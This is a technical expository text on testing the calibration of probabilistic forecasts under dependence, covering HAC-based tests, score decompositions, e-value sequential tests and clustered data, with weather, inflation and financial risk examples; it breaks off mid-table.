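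Diebold and Mariano originally estimated the long-run variance by giving full weight to sample autocovariances up to a cut-off set by the lead time. According to *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), a HAC estimator tends to give larger variance estimates than this method, particularly in large samples.

The cut-off works better for the errors of calibrated forecasts than for scores. Ben and Cleo both forecast one day ahead, so the cut-off would leave out all covariances between days. But Cleo's advantage over Ben is larger after dry days, which come in runs, and the differences between their Brier scores have an inflation factor of about 1.3.

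### Why these tests reject too often

In *HAR Inference*, Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues (2018) simulated regressions with 200 cases to measure how often nominal 5% tests reject a true hypothesis. The terms being averaged had lag-one autocorrelations of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.

| Variance estimate | Critical values | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining weights, M = 0.75n^(1/3), here 5 | Normal | 8.8% | 11.4% | 18.0% |
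| Declining weights, M = 1.3n^(1/2), here 19 | Fixed-b | 6.7% | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| Cosine waves, 0.4n^(2/3) of them, here 13 | Student's t | 6.2% | 7.1% | 9.7% |

The first row is the textbook method, and its main fault is the small bandwidth. If the autocorrelations are 0.7, 0.49 and so on, the weights capture only about 54% of the true long-run variance with M = 5, compared with about 86% with M = 19.

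A larger bandwidth makes V noisier, though, and the usual limit of 1.96 treats V as exact. Fixed-b critical values raise the limit as the ratio b = M/n grows, to allow for this noise. For M = 19 and 200 cases, the limit is about 2.25. The cosine method measures how strongly the series follows each of several slow waves and averages the squared results. Its limit comes from a t distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are waves. With 13 waves, the limit is 2.16.

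These corrections help a lot, but the last column shows that they don't fully solve the problem. *Controlling the Size of Autocorrelation Robust Tests* (2016) reaches the same conclusion about fixed-bandwidth critical values in general.

The choice of method can decide the result in a short record. In *ForeComp*, Shin and Schor (2026) compared forecasts of US output growth in the current quarter from the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a forecast of no change. They used the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016.

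| Method | Test statistic | Limit for a 5% test | Rejects equal accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No covariances | 2.79 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Declining weights, small M, normal limit | 2.24 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Declining weights, M = 9, fixed-b limit | 2.26 | 2.64 | No |
| Four cosine waves | 1.83 | 2.78 | No |
| Averages of five blocks, t limit | 2.15 | 2.78 | No |

The two methods with declining weights have almost the same statistic but lead to opposite conclusions because their limits differ. Shin and Schor recommend trusting the more cautious methods in such cases.

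That is sensible advice about the strength of the evidence, but the survey may still be better than a no-change forecast. In an earlier record of 90 quarters, from 1985 to 2007, the survey's root mean squared error was 32% lower than the no-change forecast's, with a p-value that rounds to 0.000. The later record is probably too short to show this advantage. Using similarly cautious tests, however, Coroneo and Iacone (2020) conclude in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed‐smoothing asymptotics* that the predictive abilities of this survey and its European counterpart, measured against a random walk, were "partially spurious".

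### A straight-line reliability diagram

Mincer and Zarnowitz proposed in 1969 to test forecasts by fitting the line

Yₜ = a + b Xₜ + error,

where X is the forecast and Y the outcome. If the forecasts are calibrated given the forecast value, a is 0 and b is 1, so the line is the diagonal. Cleo passes this test. Ada, who tosses a coin between 60% and 80%, has a slope of 0 and an intercept of 0.7 in the long run, so she fails. Ben always says 70%, so his record can't determine a slope.

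HAC estimates enter through the covariance matrix of the fitted coefficients,

C = (1/n) A⁻¹ Ω A⁻¹.

The matrix A is the average of (1, Xₜ)ᵀ(1, Xₜ), and Ω is the estimated long-run covariance matrix of the regression errors and their products with the forecasts. The test statistic is (â, b̂ − 1) C⁻¹ (â, b̂ − 1)ᵀ, which approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom if the forecasts are calibrated.

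The same matrix gives a pointwise 90% confidence band around the fitted line:

â + b̂x ± 1.645 √(C₁₁ + 2xC₁₂ + x²C₂₂).

Unlike the bands for isotonic curves, this band has standard theory for dependent data. However, it covers the best straight line, and the true calibration curve may differ from that line. In short records the band will also be too narrow, for the same reasons that the tests reject too often. Like the surrogate bars, it can't show whether the forecaster neglected recent information.

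### Splitting a score into three parts

A rejected regression test doesn't show how much the miscalibration matters. Dimitriadis and Puke address this by splitting the average score S, where lower is better, into

S = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

The split requires two more scores. One is the score of the recalibrated forecasts, â + b̂X, and the other is the score of the best constant forecast. Then

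- miscalibration is the original score minus the recalibrated score;
- discrimination is the constant forecast's score minus the recalibrated score;
- uncertainty is the constant forecast's score.

For the three rain forecasters, the long-run Brier scores split as follows:

| Forecaster | Score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.2200 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.21 |
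| Ben | 0.2100 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Cleo | 0.1575 | 0 | 0.0525 | 0.21 |

Ada's coin adds noise, which recalibration would remove. Cleo is better than Ben only because her forecasts distinguish between days.

The fitted line has to minimise the score that the analyst is decomposing. The miscalibration and discrimination terms then can't be negative in any sample, because the candidate lines include the diagonal and every constant. Gneiting and Resin show that isotonic regression has the same property. Logistic regression lacks it because it generally can't reproduce the diagonal.

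Dimitriadis and Puke object that isotonic recalibration lacks theory for time series and that isotonic regression overfits, which biases the estimated components and can invalidate tests. Linear recalibration requires estimating only two coefficients and is correctly specified when the forecasts are calibrated.

Dimitriadis and Puke's theory requires forecasts and outcomes to be stationary and "strong mixing", which means that events far apart in time are nearly independent and the dependence fades fast enough. Daily rain in Ben and Cleo's town meets this condition, but the houses that share a winter do not. They note that their results could extend to some non-stationary data.

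### Why zero miscalibration is a special case

Suppose temperature forecasts can be miscalibrated only by a constant bias, and the analyst corrects only for that. Under squared error, the miscalibration component is the squared bias, estimated by the square of the average error. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 degrees and an inflation factor of 3, the average of 400 errors has a standard error of 0.17 degrees.

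With a true bias of 1 degree, the estimated component falls between about 0.5 and 1.7 in 90% of records. Its distribution is roughly normal, and more so for longer records. With no bias, the true value is zero and the estimate can't fall below it, so the estimate can't be normally distributed around the true value. It averages 0.03 and exceeds 0.08 in 10% of records. Someone who assumed independence would put this 10% limit at 0.027, which a calibrated forecaster would exceed 34% of the time.

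Dimitriadis and Puke prove the general version. When the true component is positive, its estimate has a normal limit and an error that shrinks like 1/√n. Uncertainty about the fitted line doesn't affect this limit, because the score is flat around its minimum. If the true component is zero, the estimate shrinks like 1/n and, after scaling by n, its limit is a weighted sum of squared normal variables. Both cases require HAC estimates.

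This complicates comparisons. If two forecasters are equally miscalibrated, both components may be positive, or both may be zero. Dimitriadis and Puke compute a p-value p₊ for equality from the normal limit, and p-values p₁ and p₂ for each forecaster's component being zero. They combine them as

p = min{1, max[p₊, 2 × min(p₁, p₂)]}.

The test therefore rejects only if there is evidence against both possibilities. If p₊ is 0.03, p₁ is 0.20 and p₂ is 0.004, the combined p-value is 0.03. If p₂ is 0.10, the combined p-value rises to 0.20, because both forecasters may well be calibrated. The same rule works for discrimination. For quantile forecasts, whose score has a kink, p₁ and p₂ come from a quantile version of the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression.

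### Simulations with mild dependence

Dimitriadis and Puke simulated 5,000 records of 500 cases for each setting and ran the tests at a nominal level of 10%. For forecasts of a mean, the tests rejected true hypotheses at most about 10% of the time, and less often when both components were near zero. When the forecasters differed in only one component, the test for that component detected the difference more often than the Diebold–Mariano test, whose statistic also contains noise from the other component. For forecasts of the 1% quantile, the discrimination test rejected a true hypothesis too often in one setting, though less often in larger samples.

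These results provide little evidence about strongly dependent records. The simulated outcomes combine independent noise with predictors that have a lag-one autocorrelation of only 0.25. In one setting, a calibrated forecaster misses one of two relevant predictors, and the inflation factor of the resulting errors is 1.04, so ignoring dependence would have made almost no difference. With stronger dependence, the tests would probably reject too often, as other HAC tests do.

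### Inflation surveys

The first application compares one-year-ahead forecasts of US consumer price inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the Michigan Survey of Consumers over 154 quarters from 1982 to 2020. The professionals had a better average score, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.284). The two surveys were similarly calibrated. The professionals discriminated better (p = 0.037), and the consumers' forecasts showed no significant discrimination.

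Professionals plausibly know more about future inflation, but the evidence is weaker than the p-value of 0.037 suggests. Consecutive one-year forecasts share three of their four quarters. Even if quarterly surprises were independent, this overlap would make the variance of the mean forecast error about four times as large as it would be with independent errors, leaving an effective sample of about 38. HAC tests are least reliable in records like this. Dimitriadis and Puke also tested three differences (in score, miscalibration and discrimination) and found one significant, but their rule for combining p-values is cautious.

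### Risk forecasts for S&P 500 futures

The second application has far more data, with 3,617 one-day-ahead forecasts for S&P 500 futures from January 2008 to January 2022. The models forecast the variance and the 1% quantile of the daily return. Banks call this quantile Value-at-Risk, and returns should fall below it on 1% of days. The HAR model uses price movements within each day, GARCH uses only daily returns, and historical simulation takes the 1% quantile of returns over the previous 250 trading days.

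| Forecast | Model | Score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | p-value of regression test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | HAR | 1.775 | 0.034 | 6.732 | 0.001 |
| Variance | GARCH | 2.522 | 0.000 | 5.951 | 0.991 |
| 1% quantile | HAR | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 | 0.003 |
| 1% quantile | GARCH | 4.089 | 0.148 | 1.638 | 0.006 |
| 1% quantile | Historical simulation | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 | 0.321 |

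The HAR variance forecasts clearly fail the calibration test, yet recalibrating them would improve their score by only 2%.

Among the quantile forecasts, only the one with the worst score passes the calibration test. Dimitriadis and Puke see this as a sign of a potentially serious flaw in banking regulation, because regulators who test only calibration may reward uninformative forecasts. I think the criticism is fair, but the HAR quantile forecasts do have a fault that matters to a regulator. Returns fell below them on 2.3% of days, more than twice the stated rate.

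Historical simulation also passes only because the regression test uses nothing but the forecast. A test that also uses the previous four days' breaches rejects it, with a p-value of 0.004. Like Ben, it comes close to the right frequency overall but makes too little use of recent information, so its breaches cluster.

### What a straight line can miss

Suppose a forecaster uses three probabilities equally often:

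| Forecast | Event frequency | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 80% | 90% | 80% |

The best-fitting line is exactly the diagonal, so the linear miscalibration component is zero, although the true component is 0.02. Gneiting and Resin often prefer the square root of this component, which is in the units of the forecast and here is about 14 percentage points. An isotonic curve fitted to a long record would show this miscalibration, because the event frequencies never decrease as the forecast increases.

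A regression with both a linear and a squared term would also detect it, and Dimitriadis and Puke's theory permits such extra terms. But each extra term adds noise, and the p-value is no longer reliable if the analyst picks the terms after looking at the curve. Dimitriadis and Puke found no sign of curvature in their applications. This is reassuring for the futures, but they could easily have missed curvature in the inflation forecasts, since they had just 154 and these overlap.

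A calibrated forecaster's true curve is straight, so fitting only a line does not cause false alarms. If the record is long enough for the HAC estimate to be reliable, a rejection is evidence of miscalibration whatever the shape of the curve. Passing the test rules out much less, so it makes sense to also look at an isotonic curve, even without a trustworthy band.

### Moment tests for forecast distributions

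Knüppel (2011), in *Evaluating the calibration of multi-step-ahead density forecasts using raw moments*, tests forecasts of whole distributions several steps ahead with a few averages of their PIT values. He rescales each PIT value u to y = √12 × (u − ½). If the PIT is uniform, the averages of y, y², y³ and y⁴ should be close to 0, 1, 0 and 1.8. With D for the vector of differences from these values and Ω for its HAC long-run covariance matrix, the statistic

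n Dᵀ Ω⁻¹ D

is approximately chi-squared, with one degree of freedom per average.

Suppose 100 PIT values have a mean of 0.56. The average of y is then 0.21. If the analyst tests only this average and treats the cases as independent, the statistic is 4.3 and the p-value is 0.04. If the analyst instead uses an estimated long-run variance of 3, the statistic falls to 1.4 and the p-value rises to 0.23.

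Knüppel recommends using all four averages but testing the odd and even powers separately and adding the two statistics, because the odd and even powers have zero long-run covariance when forecasts are calibrated. In 200,000 simulations per setting, he compared this test with a version based on normal-transformed PIT values and with an adapted Berkowitz test that allows for first-order autocorrelation instead of testing for it. The table shows how often each test rejected calibrated forecasts at a nominal 5% level.

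| Dependence | Cases | Rescaled PIT values | Normal-transformed values | Adapted Berkowitz test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 4.7% | 12.8% | 5.0% |
| Autoregressive, r = 0.9 | 50 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 9.4% |
| Autoregressive, r = 0.9 | 200 | 7.3% | 29.2% | 6.4% |
| Autoregressive, r = 0.9 | 1,000 | 6.5% | 19.8% | 5.2% |
| One lag only, as for two-step forecasts | 1,000 | 5.0% | 8.7% | 2.3% |

The normal transformation does badly because a few extreme values dominate an average of fourth powers. Rescaled PIT values avoid this problem because they lie between −1.73 and 1.73. The adapted Berkowitz test assumes an autoregressive series, so it stays off target in the last row no matter how long the record is.

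With 50 strongly dependent cases, hardly any test is useful. After Knüppel adjusted the tests to have equal false-alarm rates, the best one detected an error of half a standard deviation in the forecast mean only 11% of the time.

Knüppel also tested 385 monthly forecasts of the exchange rate between the Swiss franc and the US dollar at each of four lead times. The forecasts were normal distributions centred on the current rate. The four-moment test rejected calibration at two and three months but not at four and five. The dependence was stronger at the longer lead times, so the test may have had too little power there. A version with only the first two moments did not reject calibration at any lead time, so the rejections at two and three months depend on including the third and fourth moments.

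## Sequential tests with e-values

The tests in the previous section are for a finished record. A forecaster who applies them every month and stops as soon as the results look bad will reject calibration too often, even with a perfect variance estimate. Tests based on e-values allow such monitoring, and for one-step-ahead forecasts they need no estimate of dependence.

### Betting at the forecaster's odds

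An e-value is a non-negative statistic with an expected value of at most one under the hypothesis tested. It works like the return on a bet. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of p, and a bettor thinks the probability is q. For each unit staked, the bettor receives q/p if it rains and (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it stays dry. If p is correct, the expected return is

p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = 1.

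Whatever q is, the bettor can't expect a profit, so large gains are evidence against the forecaster. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) uses such ratios to test whether one forecaster is better than another.

Ben says 70% every day in the town with wet spells. Suppose a bettor knows about the spells, says 85% after a wet day and 35% after a dry one, and stakes the whole capital each day, starting with 1 unit:

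| Day | Yesterday | Bettor's probability | Today | E-value | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wet | 85% | Wet | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 2 | Wet | 85% | Dry | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 3 | Dry | 35% | Dry | 2.17 | 1.32 |
| 4 | Dry | 35% | Dry | 2.17 | 2.85 |
| 5 | Dry | 35% | Wet | 0.50 | 1.43 |
| 6 | Wet | 85% | Wet | 1.21 | 1.73 |

The capital halves when the weather changes and grows when it persists. Its logarithm rises by about 0.12 a day on average, so the bettor typically has 20 units after about 25 days. Against Cleo, the bettor would get back exactly the stake every day, because her probabilities are the same as the bettor's.

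### Ville's inequality

The capital is the running product of the e-values. If the forecaster is calibrated given past information, the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939.

To see why it holds, suppose many bettors each start with 1 unit, bet against a calibrated forecaster, and stop on reaching 20 units. No bet has a positive expected profit, so their final capital can't average more than 1. If more than 5% of them reached 20, the average would be above 0.05 × 20 = 1.

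An analyst can therefore check the product after every case and reject calibration at the 5% level the first time it reaches 20. The rejection stands even if the product later falls. With an ordinary test, repeated checking can raise the error rate above the nominal level. In a simulation by Henzi and Ziegel, a t-test on 600 score differences had a nominal error rate of 5%, but stopping early if the result was significant after 150, 300 or 450 cases raised the rate to 12%.

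The cases need not be independent, as long as each e-value has an expected value of at most one given everything known before the outcome. The bettor's expected capital after the next outcome is then no more than their current capital. Because this condition applies to each case separately and the forecasts set the odds, the data don't need a stable long-run average. The weather can change with the seasons, and the forecaster can switch models. The bettor can also change strategy at any time if each bet is fixed before the outcome, and a bad strategy reduces the test's power without making it invalid.

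The guarantee doesn't cover forecasters who only get the overall frequencies right. Suppose a bettor uses a 60% chance of rain every day to bet against Ben's 70%. After a dry day, the true chance of rain is 35%, so the bettor's expected return is 0.35 × 0.6/0.7 + 0.65 × 0.4/0.3 ≈ 1.17. The bettor's wealth can reach 20 in a long dry spell more often than the inequality allows.

### Bets on PIT values

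*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) constructs similar bets for forecasts of a whole distribution. Any probability density on the interval from 0 to 1 has an average height of 1, so its height at a uniform PIT value is an e-value. For example, the density 2z is a bet that outcomes are higher than forecast. It returns 1.6 for a PIT of 0.8 and 0.6 for a PIT of 0.3.

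The method uses earlier PIT values to estimate how a forecaster is miscalibrated, since this isn't known in advance. Before each outcome, it fits a beta distribution to those values. The next e-value is the fitted density at the new PIT value. The first ten e-values are set to 1 because a fit to so few cases would be unstable. Beta densities can slope, form a U or form a hump, so they can match the usual signs of bias and wrong spread. For ensemble forecasts, the method fits a beta-binomial distribution to the ranks instead.

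These bets use only earlier PIT values, so they test whether each PIT value is uniform given the earlier ones, which is a weaker requirement than calibration given all past information. Suppose the outcome follows a normal distribution around its previous value, and the forecaster averages that distribution with a copy shifted up or down by 1 at random. Every forecast is wrong, but Arnold and colleagues show that the PIT values are independent and uniform, so their test cannot detect the error.

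They applied the method to statistically corrected ensemble forecasts for 22 German weather stations, using smoothed histograms of earlier PIT values instead of beta densities. For one-day wind forecasts at Schwerin, the e-value was above 10⁷ at the end of 2011 but close to zero at the end of the record. The forecasts were biased throughout, but the bias changed direction. The smoothed histograms still reflected the old bias after the change, so the e-value fell. The PIT histogram for the whole record looked nearly flat because the two biases cancelled out. A falling e-value therefore does not mean that forecasts have improved.

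For one-day temperature forecasts on the island of Helgoland, the e-value rose mainly in the first half of each year. The correction method had separate settings for April to September and October to March, so it did not correct a fault that occurred from January to June.

### Lead times above one step

The simple product fails when forecasts overlap. Suppose rainy and dry days are equally likely, the weather can change only every second day, and a forecaster says 50% two days ahead. These forecasts are calibrated given past information, because the forecaster issues both forecasts for a pair of days before either day happens. A bettor who always says 75% gets 1.5 for rain and 0.5 for a dry day. The two bets on a pair win or lose together, so their product is 2.25 or 0.25, with an average of 1.25.

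For a lead time of L steps, Arnold and colleagues avoid this by

1. splitting the record into L interleaved subsequences, the same split that Bröcker suggests for his one-step test;
2. multiplying the e-values within each subsequence, with bets fitted only to its own earlier cases;
3. averaging the L products.

Monthly forecasts made 12 months ahead split into 12 subsequences, one for each calendar month. Each subsequence can be treated as a series of one-step-ahead forecasts, so the product of its e-values is a valid e-value. The average of the 12 products is also valid at any date chosen in advance, because the expected value of an average equals the average of the expected values, even when the products are dependent.

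The average can have an expected value above 1 if the analyst uses the data to decide when to stop. In the example with pairs of days, the odd days form one subsequence and the even days the other. If the first day is dry, the analyst stops at once with an average of (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. If it rains, the analyst can tell from the first subsequence that the open bet in the second is certain to win, and so waits a day and stops with 1.5. The expected result is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.125.

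Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, measured a similar problem in a test of whether binary data are independent draws. The product they used is valid only for an analyst who sees just a summary of the data. An analyst who saw the full data and stopped at the first run of five zeros got an average e-value of 1.39, although the data were independent.

One remedy is to include the next L − 1 outcomes after deciding to stop, which settles all the open bets. To reject calibration as soon as the evidence is strong enough, Arnold and colleagues instead record the highest value that each subsequence's product has reached and average these running maxima. The rule is to reject when

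average of the L running maxima ≥ e × log(L)/α,

where e is the number 2.718 and the logarithm is natural.

| Lead time L | Required value at the 5% level | Required value at the 1% level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 3 | 60 | 299 |
| 6 | 97 | 487 |
| 12 | 135 | 675 |

At L = 1 the threshold is 1/α. The rule works because Ville's inequality limits the chance that a subsequence ever reaches a given level, whatever the stopping date. One divided by the running maximum is therefore a valid p-value. The factor e × log(L) is needed because the rule combines L p-values through their harmonic mean without knowing how they depend on each other. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) uses the same threshold for forecasts of several quantities at once.

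An analyst could also reject when any single subsequence reaches L/α, which is 240 for L = 12 at the 5% level. The averaging rule is easier to meet if all twelve subsequences show similar evidence, since each then needs to reach only 135. If only one subsequence shows evidence and the others never rise above 1, that one must reach about 1,600 under the averaging rule.

Henzi and Ziegel use a different and usually more conservative rule, in which they assume that every open bet loses as much as it can. If an open bet could cut its subsequence's capital to a tenth, the average product must reach 200 instead of 20. Beta densities can come close to zero, which can make the rule almost impossible to meet. If no bet can lose more than half of the capital, 40 is enough at any lead time, but bets limited in this way also win less.

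Choe and Ramdas propose to shrink each running maximum m to (m − 1 − log m)/(log m)² and average the results. This average remains a valid e-value at any stopping date, so an analyst can combine it with e-values from other tests. However, a plain 5% test then requires a large running maximum to reject, about 950 if all subsequences have the same one.

### Inflation forecasts in three economies

Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, applied these tests to monthly forecasts of annual inflation 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. At one month, they had 470 forecasts for the United States, 305 for Switzerland and 175 for the euro area, all ending in April 2025. The nine models were:

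- a no-change forecast with a normal distribution around the latest value;
- an average of the last 20 months, also with a normal distribution;
- an ensemble made of the last 20 values;
- an autoregressive model of monthly changes in inflation;
- three Bayesian vector autoregressions (BVARs), which forecast many economic series jointly;
- a dynamic factor model, which condenses many series into a few common factors;
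- a distributional random forest, a machine-learning method.

For comparison, they ran the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each full record of PIT values except the ensemble's. The two tests often gave the same result. For example, both clearly rejected the 20-month average for the United States one month ahead, and neither rejected the autoregressive model for Switzerland at any lead time. The next table shows some cases where the results differed.

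| Forecasts | Model | Full-sample p-value | Highest e-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1 month | Autoregressive | 0.260 | 18,200 |
| United States, 1 month | BVAR (Normal–Wishart prior) | 0.307 | 5.7 × 10³⁰ |
| Euro area, 1 month | Dynamic factor | 0.815 | 1.9 × 10⁷ |
| Switzerland, 1 month | BVAR (Normal–Wishart prior) | 0.966 | 20,000 |
| United States, 12 months | No change | 0.003 | 40 |
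| Euro area, 12 months | 20-month average | 0.010 | 5.1 |
| Switzerland, 12 months | 20-month average | 0.004 | 9.3 |

(For 12 months, the last column gives the peak of the average product, which can be lower than the average of the running maxima.)

For forecasts one month ahead, the sequential test found faults that the full-sample test missed, and it showed when they occurred. Evidence against the US autoregressive model built up mostly in the 1990s, and evidence against the US BVARs built up mostly in the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009. The e-value for the euro area's dynamic factor model stayed near 1 until late 2022 and then rose sharply, because the forecast distributions were too narrow for the surge in inflation.

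Sequential testing may not fully explain this result. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has little power against errors in spread, the main fault of the BVARs, and a full-sample test aimed at spread might have detected them too. The very large e-values also depend heavily on a few extreme outcomes. Under a U-shaped beta density with both parameters at 0.5, a single PIT value of 10⁻¹⁰ multiplies the capital by about 30,000 but barely changes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.

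At 12 months, the disagreements are in the opposite direction, and the full-sample test is the less trustworthy of the two. It treats PIT values as independent, although consecutive 12-month forecasts share eleven months of surprises. If dependence tripled the variance, the p-value of 0.003 for the US no-change forecast would rise to about 0.23.

Grob and colleagues conclude that the no-change and autoregressive forecasts were "surprisingly well calibrated across many regions and horizons". That is fair for Switzerland, but in the United States and the euro area both models' one-month-ahead e-values passed 100, the level they treat as a clear rejection. The one-month-ahead e-value of the euro area's random forest peaked at 113 before falling below 1. Under Ville's inequality that peak is enough to reject calibration, although they describe this as a case where only the full-sample test rejects.

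### The cost in power

The freedom to stop at any time makes errors harder to detect. Suppose a forecaster always says 70%, the true chance of rain is 80%, and the days are independent. With 119 days, an ordinary one-sided 5% test detects the error about 80% of the time. A bettor who knows the true chance reaches 20 units within those 119 days only a little over 60% of the time, and a bettor who has to learn it gets there less often.

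The simulations by Arnold and colleagues look more favourable to e-values. With 360 independent cases and rejection as soon as the e-value crossed 20, the beta e-values detected errors in spread more often than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and biases less often. But using only the final e-value gave lower rejection rates than the ordinary tests.

E-values lose more power at longer lead times, because each subsequence has fewer cases and its e-value can use only those. Henzi and Ziegel found that their e-values had less power than a Diebold–Mariano test at a lead time of one step, and that the gap was wider at two and three steps. At four airports, they also compared two versions of a rain forecasting model, one with the ensemble spread as an extra predictor. For five-day forecasts at Zurich, the Diebold–Mariano test favoured the version with the extra predictor with a p-value of 0.0002, while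 the e-value was only 2.4.

The 20-value ensemble for euro area inflation is an even clearer example. At 12 months, 61% of outcomes had the lowest or highest of the 21 possible ranks, compared with about 10% for a calibrated ensemble, yet the e-value never rose above 9.5. Each subsequence has about 14 cases, and the first ten bets in each are fixed at 1, so only about four bets can vary. A short record can't be the whole explanation, though, because at one month ahead 46% of outcomes had an extreme rank and the e-value never rose above 1.

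### Evidence without a band

An e-value measures the evidence against calibration, not the size of the error. If a forecaster says 70% and the true chance of rain is 80%, a well-informed bettor would typically reach an e-value of 10⁷ after about 630 cases. If the true chance is 71%, the bettor would typically reach the same e-value after about 67,000 cases, even though an error this small matters to hardly any users and the larger one matters to most.

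A single e-value also doesn't show what kind of fault the forecasts have. Arnold et al. and Grob et al. therefore plot the fitted densities for different periods, without error bands, to show whether the forecasts were biased, too narrow or too wide.

Something close to a band exists for PIT diagrams. Howard and Ramdas constructed confidence bands for a distribution function that remain valid however often the analyst checks the data, and Arnold and colleagues note that these could be used to test whether PIT values are uniform. The e-value tests provide neither a consistency band nor a confidence band for reliability diagrams. Reliability diagrams are used to check calibration given the forecast value, and Arnold and colleagues leave sequential tests of this property to future work. *Bet on Features* (2026) extends betting tests to forecasts of a single quantile and tests their calibration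 with respect to chosen features of each case, but it also produces evidence over time rather than a band.

For yes-or-no events with a lead time of one step, an analyst could combine the two tools by fitting a PAV curve to the earlier cases and using its value at the new forecast as the bettor's probability. The curve would show where the forecasts seem to be wrong, and the bettor's capital would measure the strength of the evidence. The bettor would have to avoid probabilities of 0 and 1, which PAV often produces at the ends of the curve, because a single wrong bet at either value would lose all the capital.

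## Forecasts that share a day, a region or an event

Forecast cases can also depend on each other for reasons unrelated to their order in time. A weather front can make the same forecast wrong at fifty stations on one day, and one court ruling can settle a dozen forecasting questions. Even weak correlation within such groups can make a large record only as informative as a much smaller set of independent cases.

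### Why calibration allows simultaneous errors

Suppose a front will either bring rain to both of two neighbouring towns tomorrow or miss both, with a 50% chance of each. A forecaster who says 50% for each town is calibrated given past information, but the two errors are always identical.

The proof that one-step errors are uncorrelated doesn't apply to the two towns, because the forecaster issues both forecasts before either outcome is known. Calibration fixes the chance of rain in each town separately, but the chance of rain in both could be anything from 0 to 50%.

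The proof still works across days. When forecasts are made one day ahead, each day's total error over all towns has mean zero given everything known the day before, so the daily totals are uncorrelated. Each day can then count as a separate piece of evidence, however strongly the towns depend on each other.

### The variance factor for groups

Take groups of m cases whose errors have equal variance σ². Any two errors in the same group have correlation r, and errors in different groups are uncorrelated. The variance of a group's total contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so for n cases in all

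Var(average error) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)r].

With 50 stations on 100 days and r = 0.1, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The 5,000 cases carry about as much information as 850 independent ones, and the correct band is 2.4 times as wide as the usual one.

| Stations | Cases in 100 days | Variance factor | Effective sample size | Coverage of the usual 90% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 90% |
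| 10 | 1,000 | 1.9 | 526 | 77% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 5.9 | 847 | 50% |
| 500 | 50,000 | 50.9 | 982 | 18% |

Adding stations cannot raise the effective sample size above 100/r = 1,000. Doubling the number of days doubles the effective sample size. The houses that shared a winter are the extreme case because they all belong to one group.

A correlation of 0.1 between stations is easy to overlook, because an estimate from a single pair over 100 days has a standard error of about 0.1.

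In a reliability diagram, m is the number of stations that fall in the same bin on the same day. If a bin holds five stations on each of 100 days, its 500 cases are equivalent to about 357 independent cases. If it holds all 50 stations on ten days and none on the others, they are equivalent to only about 85. The second pattern is common for nearby stations because they usually get similar forecasts.

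### Counting groups instead of cases

The simplest remedy is to resample whole groups. For the 50 stations, a program draws 100 days with replacement, takes all 50 cases from each day drawn, and refits the reliability curve. This preserves the correlation between stations without an estimate of r.

A cluster-robust standard error replaces the resampling with a formula. Suppose a forecaster says 50% for three stations on each of six days:

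| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet stations | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total error | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Squared | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.25 |

The squares add up to 9.5, which estimates the variance of the number of wet cases. For 18 independent cases the variance would be 18 × 0.25 = 4.5, so the bar should be about 1.45 times as long as usual. The errors are measured from the forecast, so this gives a consistency bar. Resampling whole days gives a confidence band, but for isotonic curves it still has the bootstrap's problems with monotone estimates.

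As with overlapping forecasts, the analyst has to average the e-values of 50 simultaneous forecasts instead of multiplying them. If the lead time is one day, the analyst can then multiply the daily averages.

If the groups also depend on each other over time, the analyst can resample blocks of consecutive days, keeping all the stations in each block. *Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations* (2026) does this for hourly flood forecasts in Miami-Dade, Florida. It divides the test year into 52 seven-day blocks, which keep the overlapping forecasts and the stations together. For a separate set of 150 simulated storms, it resamples whole storms.

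### Too few groups, or groups that overlap

These methods need a fair number of groups. Even if the groups are equally large and their totals are normally distributed, a nominal 90% interval from resampling covers the true average about 88% of the time with 30 groups, 85% with 10 and 78% with 5. Using limits from a t distribution improves coverage, but coverage can be much lower when the groups differ greatly in size.

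*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper on testing language models, makes the same criticism of using clustered standard errors with few questions. It identifies no ready-made frequentist method for such data and discusses a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate.

A resample of a few groups may also contain no events. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) resampled whole recordings for one of its data sets. In 1,100 of 10,000 resamples, at least one lead time had only one kind of outcome, so the intervals are approximate.

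Spatial blocks also require a compromise over size, because a storm can cross from one block to another. Small blocks put neighbouring stations in different groups, while large blocks leave few groups. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) compared three choices of block for 540 gauges when estimating an upper bound on the score gap associated with having a gauge's data in a model's training set.

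| Unit resampled | Number of units | Upper bound for the smallest model listed |
|---|---|---|
| Single gauge | 540 | 5.2% |
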